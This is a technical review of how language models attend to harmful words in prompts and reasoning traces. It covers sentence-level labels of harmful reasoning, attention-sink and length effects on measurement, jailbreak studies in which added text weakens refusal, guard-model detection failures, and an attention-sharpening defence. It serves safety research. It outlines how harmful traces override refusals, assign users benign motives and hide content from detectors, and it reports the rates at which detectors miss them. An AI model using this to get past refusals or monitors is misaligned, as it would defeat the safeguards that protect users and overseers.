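Philosophers also distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, illustrate this with "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. They tested whether models could tell hateful or false statements from replies that repeat such statements to dispute them. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation for real uses. Informal replies often lack quotation marks, which makes the task harder, and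 traces probably have the same problem. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a word list will still produce them because it matches words regardless of the rest of the sentence.

The opposite problem is a harmful plan in ordinary words. "He gets back on Friday, so Thursday evening is the best time to collect it" contains no words that would be on a list, but in the trace about the bike it plans the theft. *ReasoningShield* (2025) shows that this happens in real traces. In a pilot with 200 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it looked at the shortest traces and found that existing safety detectors caught only 4% to 36% of the harmful ones. Many of the traces presented harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education but kept content that someone could misuse.

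### Labelling sentences instead of words

HarmThoughts, the dataset of harmful reasoning traces, avoids the problem of single words by labelling what each sentence does. The traces come from four open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kakkar and colleagues give each sentence exactly one of 16 labels, which fall into these groups:

| Group | What the sentences do | Share of sentences |
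|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Override a refusal, present the request as acceptable, or add an empty disclaimer | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assign the user a harmless motive, or adopt a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Break the task into steps, supply knowledge, check it, or get around obstacles | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Explain how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Resisting harm | Note a risk, cite a rule, or suggest a safe alternative | 8.5% |
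| Neutral | Ask what the user wants, weigh the ethics, or fill space | 22.6% |

These labels can distinguish the two sentences about stealing a bike. The excuse about a security professional in the credit card case would also fit under them, as assigning the user a harmless motive. A researcher could then add up attention separately for sentences that enable compliance and sentences that resist harm, instead of using one total for all harmful words.

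Kakkar and colleagues used a screening test to choose eight annotators from twelve candidates and divided them into two groups of four. The groups labelled 359 and 332 sentences, with agreement of 0.74 and 0.80 respectively. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled the final labels by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset for about $22. Its instructions included the whole trace, the definitions and 13 human-labelled traces as examples.

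People agreed well with each other, but the evidence for Claude's labels is thin. Kakkar and colleagues showed that each label was about as common in the full dataset as in the human sample, but two annotators can use a label equally often and still give it to different sentences. A better test would compare Claude's labels with human labels on traces that were not among its examples, but this seems to have been impossible because people had labelled only 13 traces.

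Splitting the text into sentences also introduces errors. In one published example, a single "sentence" contains more than 300 words and covers several stages of the reasoning. It gets only one label, so an attention score for it would mix all of those stages.

Detectors score poorly on the 16 labels. Kakkar and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The best general-purpose model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples, reached 0.56. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.64 after training on the dataset. Methods that use a model's internal values scored about 0.25 to 0.50 on all 16 labels, but 0.70 to over 0.85 when the task was only to separate harmful sentences from safe ones. Since nearly all the labels come from Claude, these scores mostly measure agreement with Claude.

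The simpler distinction may therefore be more reliable for an attention study, but it would make the dataset somewhat less useful because it would no longer separate an excuse from an instruction.

*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) provides another set of sentence labels, assigned by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each sentence can have up to three labels, which suits a sentence that admits a crime and then offers help with it. According to Kakkar and colleagues, the dataset contains mainly refusals, so it covers cases that HarmThoughts leaves out. Final answers tended to be more harmful when sentences in the trace were labeled as detailing a harmful method, and less harmful when they were labeled as suggesting a safe alternative.

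### How labelling errors change the result

Even a marker that looks accurate can be wrong about most of the words it marks. Suppose 10 of the 200 words in a trace are harmful. The marker finds 8 of them and wrongly marks 5% of the other 190, or about 10 words. Of the 18 words it marks, 10 (56%) are not harmful.

Now suppose each harmful word gets three times as much attention as each harmless one. If a harmless word scores 1 unit, the marked words have an average score of

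$$\frac{8 \times 3 + 10 \times 1}{18} \approx 1.9$$

instead of 3. The errors hide much of the model's preference for harmful words.

The same marker does better on a short prompt that is mostly about the harmful request. If a prompt has 20 words and 5 are harmful, the marker finds 4 of them and wrongly marks about 1 of the other 15. The average score of its marked words is then

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 1 \times 1}{5} = 2.6.$$

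The marker's errors would make the model seem to attend more strongly to harmful words in the prompt than in the trace, although its actual attention to them is equally strong in both. Collecting more conversations won't remove this difference, because the marker makes the same kinds of errors in each one.

### Checking the labels

At least two people should independently label the harmful words in a sample of prompts and traces, and the study should report how well they agree. They should not see the model's final answer, since knowing that the model complied might lead them to label more words in the trace as harmful. The study can use the same sample to measure the marker's precision and recall, which it should report separately for prompts and traces.

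Plain percentage agreement is misleading because most words are harmless. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 200 words and agree on 6 of them. They disagree on 8 words and agree on the other 192, which is 96%. Cohen's kappa, the measure used in *MUTEX*, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$. Kappa works when annotators judge every word separately, but Kasner and colleagues point out that if annotators can mark phrases of any length, there is no fixed set of items to agree on, so kappa doesn't work. They use F1 for overlapping phrases and a measure called gamma that also gives credit for near misses.

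The study should also repeat the whole analysis with a second marker. If attention to harmful words in the trace is higher in compliant answers with both markers, the finding is less likely to depend on one marker's mistakes. The second marker should work differently from the first. For instance, if the first uses a word list, the second could label sentences, because two word lists would both miss a harmful plan written in ordinary words.

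A third run could leave out sentences that only restate or reject the request. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) used a similar check on replies to hate speech that had scored high for toxicity. Removing quoted text and replacing common slurs with "person" barely changed the scores, so quotes and mentions of slurs did not explain the high toxicity. The same check could change the result much more in reasoning traces, which often begin by restating the request.

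## How can a short prompt be compared with a long reasoning trace?

A researcher can add up the attention scores of the marked harmful words in the prompt and in the trace, then compare the two sums. The trace will often have the larger sum simply because it is longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives ten times as much to 200 words as to 20, whatever the words mean. Dividing each sum can correct for this, but the choice of divisor can also reverse the result.

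### Three measures, three answers

In this invented example, half of the average answer token's attention goes to the attention sink, the token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning.

| Where the attention goes | Attention | Part of it on harmful words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | 0.50 | none |
| Prompt, 20 words | 0.05 | 0.01, on 2 words |
| Reasoning trace, 200 words | 0.20 | 0.02, on 10 words |
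| Earlier answer tokens | 0.25 | not counted |

For a span $S$ with words $W_S$, of which the words $H_S$ are harmful, and with $A_w$ as the score of word $w$, the three measures are

$$\text{mass} = \sum_{w \in H_S} A_w, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\text{mass}}{\sum_{w \in W_S} A_w}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share}}{|H_S| \,/\, |W_S|}$$

Attention mass is the total attention on the span's harmful words. The within-span share is this mass divided by the attention on all the span's words. The density-adjusted ratio is the share divided by the fraction of the span's words that are harmful, so a value of 1 means that harmful words get as much attention on average as the span's other words.

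| Measure | Prompt | Trace | Higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.01 | 0.02 | Trace |
| Within-span share | 0.01 / 0.05 = 20% | 0.02 / 0.20 = 10% | Prompt |
| Density-adjusted ratio | 20% / 10% = 2 | 10% / 5% = 2 | Neither |

Depending on the measure, a researcher could report from the same conversation that the model attends more to harmful words in the trace, more to those in the prompt, or equally to both. Mass is the right measure of how much of the answer's attention goes to harmful words in each place. The ratio is the right measure of whether a harmful word gets more attention than the words around it. The share is the hardest to interpret because it rises both when each harmful word gets more attention and when the span contains more harmful words.

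The ratio looks like the fairest of the three, but it also depends on how common harmful words are. It compares harmful words with *all* words in the span, including the harmful ones. If each harmful word gets $k$ times as much attention as each harmless one, and a fraction $d$ of the words are harmful, the ratio is

$$\frac{k}{1 + d\,(k-1)}$$

If the average harmful word gets three times as much attention as the average harmless word, the ratio of harmful words' share of attention to their share of the text is 2.7 in a trace where 5% of the words are harmful, but only 1.5 in a prompt where half are. The prompt's ratio could never exceed 2, even if all its attention went to harmful words. Reporting $k$, the average attention score of a harmful word divided by that of a harmless word (here, $k = 3$), avoids this problem.

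The ratio also rises if harmful words have more tokens than harmless ones. Suppose the two harmful words in the example prompt have three tokens each and the other 18 words have one each. The harmful words then make up 6 of 24 tokens, or 25%, and receive 20% of the attention. Dividing that 20% by the fraction of tokens instead of words gives a ratio of 0.8, so the apparent preference for harmful words disappears.

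The ratio is also undefined when a span contains no harmful words, because it would be zero divided by zero. The traces of short refusals may well contain none. If the study drops these refusals, it compares compliant answers only with refusals whose traces contain harmful words.

### Why one token gets so much attention

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless text with limited memory, so they let each token attend only to the most recent ones. This failed as soon as the first tokens were no longer included. On a long book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

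They then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The position of these tokens therefore matters far more than their content. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax weights having to sum to 1, which means a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are a convenient place because every later token can attend to them.

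Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training small models with different kinds of attention. They counted the heads in which the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. With softmax, 18% of heads met this condition. With a sigmoid function, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, 0.4% did, and when they forced the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, 30% did. In models with 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unconstrained sigmoid cut the share of these heads from 45% to 2.5% and made predictions only slightly worse.

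This is strong evidence for Gu and colleagues' claim that the sum-to-1 rule is at least part of the cause of the sink. They also found that the first token in Llama 3 has an unusually small value vector. A head can therefore give that token most of its attention and still pass on very little information. The learned extra term in gpt-oss has a similar effect without using a real token, because it lets a head attend to nothing.

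*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attending to the sink helps keep tokens distinct. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers their states can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves those states almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best". The effect of the change spread much further through the layers when they removed the token that opens the sequence.

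They also found a head in Gemma that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the sink otherwise. A head that responds to harmful words might behave the same way, with nearly all its attention on the sink until a harmful word appears.

These explanations are compatible. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere. The first token is an easy place to learn to put it, and doing so is useful because it reduces mixing. However, the mechanism seems to vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that each component behind the sink in GPT-2 is missing from some other model that still has a sink. It also mentions reports of architectures with little or no sink, so researchers have to check each new model for one.

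The size of the sink also varies a lot between models. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token received more than 0.8 of the attention in 46% of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. If the sink in our example took 0.80 instead of 0.50 and everything else shrank in proportion, the harmful masses would fall from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.004 and 0.008, but the shares and ratios wouldn't change. Attention mass is therefore a poor measure for comparing models.

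### What the sink does to the comparison

The sink is usually at the start of the sequence, so code that doesn't exclude it will count it as part of the prompt. In the example, attention on the prompt would then be 0.55 instead of 0.05, and the share of it on harmful words would fall from 20% to 1.8%. The density-adjusted ratio would fall from 2 to about 0.2, wrongly suggesting that the model attends less to harmful words than to other words in the prompt. The trace's figures would not change.

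The sink may explain a disagreement between two studies of the same model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the final answer token gives 71% of its attention to the question and 29% to the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues counted the opening token separately. They found that it received noticeable attention and that answer tokens attended much less to the question than to the reasoning.

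Basu and Chakraborty report two figures that add up to 100%, and don't mention removing the sink. In our example, the prompt gets 73% of the attention on prompt and trace if we include the sink, and 20% if we exclude it. A sink could therefore explain the whole disagreement, but other differences could contribute. Basu and Chakraborty used only 15 problems, from an easier set, and measured attention from one answer token instead of all answer tokens.

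Lin and colleagues skip the first answer token, but this does not remove the attention sink at the opening token, and their definition of the share describes no other step to exclude it. The sink is still excluded if their list of prompt words contains only the user's own words, but it is included in the denominator if the list contains every token before the trace.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, remove the sink from the right place. They discard the attention on the first three input tokens and divide the rest by its new total, so that it sums to 1 again:

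$$\text{attention on a span} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{span},\, i > 3} A_i}{\sum_{j > 3} A_j}$$

If we drop the single sink token in our example, the remaining attention is 0.50. Dividing by this gives 0.10 for the prompt, 0.40 for the trace and 0.50 for the earlier answer tokens. The harmful mass is 0.02 in the prompt and 0.04 in the trace, so the harmful shares are still 20% and 10%. Renormalising therefore changes the masses, but the shares only require that the sink be left out of the prompt.

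Three tokens is a reasonable choice, but it won't suit every model. When Xiao and colleagues restored only the first token in Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 11.9. It fell to 9.6 with the first four tokens and 9.5 with the first eight, so several tokens evidently acted as attention sinks in that model. In other models, the first token may be the only sink, and the third may already be a word of the request.

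A researcher shouldn't delete the opening token from the text itself. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on text that always began with the same token. When they left that token out after training, the sink disappeared, but the model became far worse at predicting text. In a model trained without a fixed opening token, the sink formed on whatever token came first, so deleting the opening token could turn the first word of the request into the sink.

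Sinks can also appear inside the trace. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks on full stops and line breaks. A long trace has many of both, so it is safer to count punctuation and line breaks separately from words.

Removing every token with very high attention could remove a harmful word too. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, therefore counts a token as a sink only if it receives very high attention and carries little meaning. The survey also describes a rule that flags a token as a candidate if the attention it receives from the whole sequence is, for example, 1,000 times the average. At that threshold, the rule would find no sinks in a short conversation. Each token gives out attention that sums to 1, so the average received is also 1, and no token in a 500-token sequence can receive more than 500.

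### Averaging before or after dividing

A share can be computed once from averaged attention, or computed in each layer and then averaged. The two results can be very different. Suppose two layers attend to the harmful words in a span as follows.

| | On harmful words | On the whole span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Layer 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.21 | |

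The mean of the two shares is about 26%, while the share of the means is 0.01 / 0.21, or 4.8%. The first method weights both layers equally. The second weights each layer by how much attention it gives the span, so layer 2 counts 20 times as much as layer 1.

The share of the means is usually the better choice for layers and heads. A head with 99% of its attention on the sink has 1% left for other tokens, and most of that may be noise. If the researcher computes a share for each head before averaging, this noise counts as much as the attention of a head that attends mostly to the trace. In a model like the largest Llama 3.1, where more than three quarters of the heads attend mainly to the sink, such heads would dominate the result.

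However, a small amount of attention isn't always noise. If layer 1 contained a head that attends to harmful words, but such words were rare, the share of the means would almost hide it. Reporting both numbers shows whether the result depends on the method.

The same issue arises when a researcher renormalises after removing the sink. Zhu and colleagues average over heads and layers before renormalising, so heads with a strong sink have little influence on the result. Renormalising each head first would give all heads equal influence.

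For conversations, it makes more sense to compute the measure in each one first and average afterwards. The model complies or refuses once per conversation, so each should count once. Ratios need some care here. If one conversation has a ratio of 4 and another 0.25, their mean is 2.1, which looks like a clear preference for harmful words, although the two deviate from 1 by the same factor in opposite directions. The geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, is 1. (It doesn't work if one of the ratios is zero, so the median may be more practical.)

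### Length and distance

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of length bias in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. A head in the first layer seemed to attend strongly to the reasoning, but only because the reasoning was long. The head spread its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Heads in the middle layers were less affected by length.

The share and the ratio handle a head like this correctly. If it spreads its attention evenly over all words, the ratio is 1 in a span of any length. They are less reliable for a head that attends to one particular word. Suppose a trace of 200 words receives 0.20 of the attention, and its only harmful word gets 0.02 of that. The share is 10% and the ratio is 20. In a trace of 2,000 words with the same attention on the trace and on the word, the share is still 10%, but the ratio is 200. The ratio rises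 only because there are more harmless words, so each gets less attention.

Short prompts have the opposite problem, because the result depends on only a few words. If two of a prompt's 20 words are harmful, a researcher can compute the share for all 190 possible pairs of words and count how many score at least as high as the harmful pair. If 40 do, a ratio of 2 is weak evidence. A long trace has too many combinations to test them all, but a few thousand random ones are enough.

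Distance affects the comparison because the trace comes between the prompt and the answer. Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that answer tokens attend little to the question partly because it is far away and partly because it is short.

Zhu and colleagues' results illustrate how much distance may matter. They gave three reasoning models maths problems and filled in the models' reasoning with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The models sometimes answered directly and other times started to reason anyway. The table shows attention from the query token, which was the last token of the input and came just after this sentence. It covers layers 21 to 30 and leaves out the first three tokens.

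| Model | Question: answered directly | Question: reasoned anyway | Filled-in reasoning: answered directly | Filled-in reasoning: reasoned anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 11.9% | 14.8% | 66.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 25.5% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14.4% | 18.8% | 51.0% | 44.2% |

In every row, a stock seven-word sentence and its surrounding markers received more attention than the problem the model had to solve. Nearness is the most obvious explanation, although the markers and the unusual content may also contribute. Length bias would have favoured the problem in most cases, so distance can affect attention more than length does.

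Zhu and colleagues were more interested in the difference between the two behaviours. All three models attended more to the question when they went on to reason. The comparison is fair for the filled-in sentence, which was always the same, but the questions varied, and the measure adds up attention over the whole question without adjusting for its length. The models went on to reason far more often on hard problems, so if those were also longer, length could account for part of the difference in attention.

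An intervention gives some support to their reading. Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the question while the model was writing, in cases where it had reasoned anyway. On the two easier sets of problems, 4% to 26% of these cases switched to a direct answer, depending on the model and the set, and many of the new answers were wrong. None switched on the hardest set. Attention to the question therefore seems to matter for some of this behaviour, but most of it continued when that attention was blocked.

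Distance also affects attention within a trace. Suppose the trace in our first example has all 10 harmful words in its first half, where it restates the request. The first half receives 0.05 of the attention and the second half, which is closer to the answer, receives 0.15, spread evenly over the words in each half. The harmful words receive 0.005 in total, which is 2.5% of the attention on the trace. They make up 5% of its words, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is below 1 only because recent words receive more attention, but it could be mistaken for a sign that the model avoids harmful words.

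A fairer method compares each harmful word with harmless words in similar positions, such as the ten on either side of it. In this example, that gives the correct ratio of 1. The method doesn't work in a 20-word prompt, where all the words are neighbours, but there is little need for it there because the words are at similar distances.

### Shuffling the reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty tried a more general way of separating attention to position from attention to content. They had a model reason about a problem, shuffled the sentences of its reasoning at random, and measured attention from the final answer token to the reasoning in both versions. Shuffling should change this attention if the model follows the content, but not if it attends to the reasoning only because of where it is.

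The study tested three open models on five tasks, with 50 examples each. The table shows the gap between the real and the shuffled reasoning in percentage points. Attention counts as "semantic" if the gap is at least 7 points and "positional" if it is smaller.

| Task | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Common sense | 3 | 15 | 8 |
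| Science questions | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Medical questions | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The smallest model has clearly smaller gaps than the other two. Basu and Chakraborty also conclude that the DeepSeek model, which was built for reasoning, has the largest gaps, but they base this on the sentiment task. Over all five tasks, the average gap is about 10 points for both the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B.

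It is unclear exactly what the gaps measure, because Basu and Chakraborty define them as the "attention drop" on the real reasoning minus the drop on the shuffled reasoning but never explain what the attention drops from. They justify the 7-point limit by a natural break in the results, but the results include gaps of 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8 points, with no visible break. The table also gives no margins of error. A gap of 6 points and one of 7 shouldn't count as different kinds of attention on this evidence.

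They also describe the 29% of attention that the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to its reasoning as largely positional, but the shuffling test didn't include that model. The most closely related model it did include, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, was only narrowly classed as semantic on the same maths task.

Shuffling sentences has a more basic limitation for harmful words, because it keeps every word. If a head attends to "steal" wherever the sentence ends up, its attention will barely change, and the test will classify it as positional even though it responds only to the word. The test measures whether the *order* of the sentences matters. This might also explain an odd result for Qwen3-0.6B, whose gap on school maths was zero even though removing a single step from its reasoning changed the answer 55% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that the model uses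 its reasoning through position alone, but it could just as well be using the numbers in each sentence without depending much on their order.

Shuffling is still useful for checking distance bias. If harmful words near the end of the trace score high only because they are close to the answer, their average score should fall when shuffling spreads them across the trace. A single random order may leave them near the end, so the researcher should average over many orders.

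A better way to test whether a harmful word's meaning attracts attention is to keep the order and change the word. The researcher could replace "steal" with a word that has the same number of tokens, such as "paint", and run the text through the model again. This keeps the length, distance and the rest of the text the same. If "paint" gets as much attention as "steal" did, the attention wasn't due to the harmful meaning.

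## What have attention measurements found?

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how answers attend to reasoning, but they used ordinary questions, not harmful requests. They tested three Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, they analysed 100 answers to maths problems from MATH-500 and 100 to questions from WildBench, a set of real user queries on many subjects.

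In all three models, the answer tokens attended more in total to the reasoning than to the question, but the reasoning was also longer and closer to the answer.

### Heads that follow the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the ten heads in each model that gave the reasoning the most attention. Most were in the middle layers, such as layers 14 to 22 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 to 20 in the smallest one. They plotted one of these heads per model. Each attended to the start of the trace as the answer began, and its attention moved forward through the trace as the answer went on. Chen, Liu and colleagues found the same forward movement with their attention centroid.

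The movement often stopped near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the trace starts to check a solution or try another. If a trace contained several solutions, the head sometimes followed more than one at once. Eight of the top ten heads were the same on both sets of questions, so they don't seem to be specific to maths. However, the plots show selected heads on a few selected problems, and Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often the pattern occurred.

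The early-layer heads that score high only because the reasoning is long showed no such movement. If a study of harmful words selected heads by their total attention to the trace, it would include these early-layer heads too.

### Changing one token of the reasoning

To test whether answers depend on the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They used pairs of questions with different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers gave both texts the same closing phrases and padded them to the same length so that the tokens lined up.

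They then ran the hexagon text again, but replaced the internal state at the reasoning token that gives the result, "6", with the state at "5" from the pentagon text. The question and the rest of the reasoning were still about a hexagon. To measure the effect, they used logits, the scores that a model gives possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If $D$ is the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6", the normalised effect is

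$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{hexagon}}}{D_{\text{pentagon}} - D_{\text{hexagon}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model now prefers "5" as strongly as it did in the pentagon text.

The effect reached about 0.5 in this example, and other pairs showed a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested 59 pairs on the 8-billion-parameter model, 67 on the 7-billion one and 22 on the smallest, whose reasoning often ran past the length limit. They call the patch highly effective in flipping the answer, which seems generous. If $D$ is 2 for the pentagon and −2 for the hexagon, an effect of 0.5 gives $D = 0$, a tie. Still, that is a large effect for a single token's state when the question and the rest of the reasoning point to the other answer.

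Patching the reasoning token had less effect in later layers, and patching the last tokens of the answer began to have an effect at about the same depth. This suggests that the model moves the result from the reasoning to the answer in these layers. The heads that follow the reasoning are in roughly the same layers. But Zhang and colleagues changed the states that heads read from, not the attention weights, so the test doesn't show that those heads carry the result. The effect was also larger when the same formatting tag came before the result in both the reasoning and the answer, so some of it may come from heads that find an earlier copy of a tag and repeat what followed it.

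*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by inserting text into the trace. The three models it tested normally included an expected element in over 99% of their answers. When a hint was inserted into the trace, the two Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 26% or 44%, depending on the kind of hint. Together, the two studies are good evidence that answers depend on the reasoning, though neither test compared refusals with compliant answers.

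### Attention to the request as refusal fails

Hu, Chen and Ho (*Attention Slipping*, 2025) studied refusals in models that write no reasoning trace (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters). They put extra text around 100 harmful requests and measured attention to the request as changes to that text made the models comply more often. Their query token was the last input token, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.

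For each head, they computed an attention rate:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the extra text}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

In Gemma 2, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. It also fell clearly in the other three models.

A rate below 1 is what one would expect from adding almost any text, because the attention weights must still sum to 1. Suppose that the exponentials of a head's scores sum to $R$ for the request, $B$ for the rest of the original input and $E$ for the extra text. If the extra text doesn't change $R$ or $B$, the rate is

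$$\frac{R / (R + B + E)}{R / (R + B)} = \frac{R + B}{R + B + E}$$

With $R = 2$, $B = 6$ and $E = 2$, the rate is 0.8, even though the head's scores for the request have not changed. Gemma's starting rate of 0.8 may therefore be due only to the presence of extra text.

The fall to 0.3 is more informative. In this example, $E$ would have to rise from 2 to about 18.7. A much longer text could raise it that much, but Hu and colleagues kept the extra text at 60 tokens throughout, so the fall must come from what the text contained. Either the extra tokens scored higher or the request scored lower, and we can't tell which from the attention rate.

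The formula is a simplification because extra text can also change the scores of the original tokens. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that when AI agents work through many steps, added text changes queries and keys, so the softmax alone doesn't prove that attention to a safety instruction must fall. If the text comes after the request, the request's keys stay the same because tokens can't attend to later ones, but the query can still change.

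Only some of the comparisons by Hu and colleagues hold the length fixed:

| Comparison | Same length? |
|---|---|
| Request alone and request with extra text | No |
| Extra text at the start and end of the process | Yes, 60 tokens |
| Extra text before and after replacing parts of it with a placeholder | Roughly |
| Input with and without two earlier defences | Roughly |
| Different kinds of extra text | No |

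In the placeholder comparison, Hu and colleagues replaced between an eighth and all of the extra text with the letter "x". The more they replaced, the higher the attention rate and the less often the models complied. They also tested two earlier defences that alter the input without adding to it, and stronger versions of both raised the attention rate and reduced compliance. These results agree with the fall in Gemma, but a string of x's is unusual text, and models may attend to it less than to ordinary sentences. Harmless sentences of the same length would make a better control.

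### Length in guard models

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated length from content more directly. They studied guard models, which read a text and label it safe or unsafe. They placed an unsafe passage among harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. For comparison, they filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage.

| | Harmless filler | Copies of the unsafe passage |
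|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts detected at 256 words | 76.0% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe texts detected at 32,768 words | 25.1% | 67.5% |
| Attention to unsafe text | Fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 | Rose |

The attention figures come from six guard models, with the last input token as the query. Detection fell by 51 percentage points with harmless filler and by 18 with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from the surrounding text, but length alone also reduced detection.

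The attention result for the copies is less impressive because it was almost inevitable. Apart from the guard model's own instructions and formatting, the whole input was unsafe text, so the model had little else to attend to.

Harmless filler made the text 128 times longer, so a passage of fixed length made up a 128 times smaller fraction of it. If attention to the passage fell only by a factor of 3 to 5, its density-adjusted ratio rose by a factor of about 25 to 43. The guard models gave the passage less attention in total, but far more than its share of the text would suggest. Reporting only the attention mass would make the models seem to focus less on unsafe words.

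After removing the effect of length, Chen, Wu and Hu still found a correlation of 0.56 between attention to the passage and detection, so length alone is unlikely to explain why both fell. They calculated the correlation from 48 averages, from six models at eight lengths, so differences between the models may explain part of it.

They also found that the 5% of heads that attended most to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to it, depending on the model. The heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the filler were mostly in layers 40% to 70% of the way through the model.

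### Sharpening attention as a defence

Hu and colleagues used their finding to design a defence that makes attention more concentrated. For each token the model generates, it divides the attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before taking the exponential:

$$a'_j = M\,\frac{\exp(s_j / T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m / T)}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of input token $j$, the sum runs over all input tokens, and $M$ is the total attention on the input before the change. This total therefore stays the same, but tokens with high scores get more of it. For instance, if three tokens make up the whole input and have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

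Hu and colleagues tested the defence on prompts that had made each model comply. They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 805 ordinary instructions with an older model's and judge which were better. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Ordinary answers preferred to the older model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
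| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening halved the number of harmful answers and slightly reduced quality, and unlike the other two methods it needs no extra passes through the model. But Token Highlighter, which weakens the input tokens that matter most to the model's compliance, did slightly better on both measures. The results varied widely between models, from 28% harmful answers in Gemma to 75% in Mistral. In a separate test where the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it, the average rate of harmful answers was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the models that were easiest to attack.

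This success doesn't confirm that the defence works by restoring attention to the request. In the example with three weights, sharpening lowers the middle weight from 0.3 to 0.20. If the harmful request had that weight and the extra text had the 0.6, the request would get less attention than before. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model might then lose track of the request and give an irrelevant answer, which would also count as a success for the defence. To find out which happens, one could measure attention to the request after sharpening and count refusals separately from irrelevant answers.

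### Harmful words in the prompt and the reasoning

Unlike the studies above, Lin and colleagues compared attention to harmful words in the prompt with attention to harmful words in the reasoning trace. They hand-labelled 100 cases on Qwen3-8B (42 compliances and 58 refusals). When the model complied, harmful words received a smaller share of the attention within the prompt and a larger share within the reasoning trace than when it refused. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

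*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that attention to a harmful request, relative to other parts of the same prompt, fell as the reasoning grew longer. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention to the original input falls during long reasoning.

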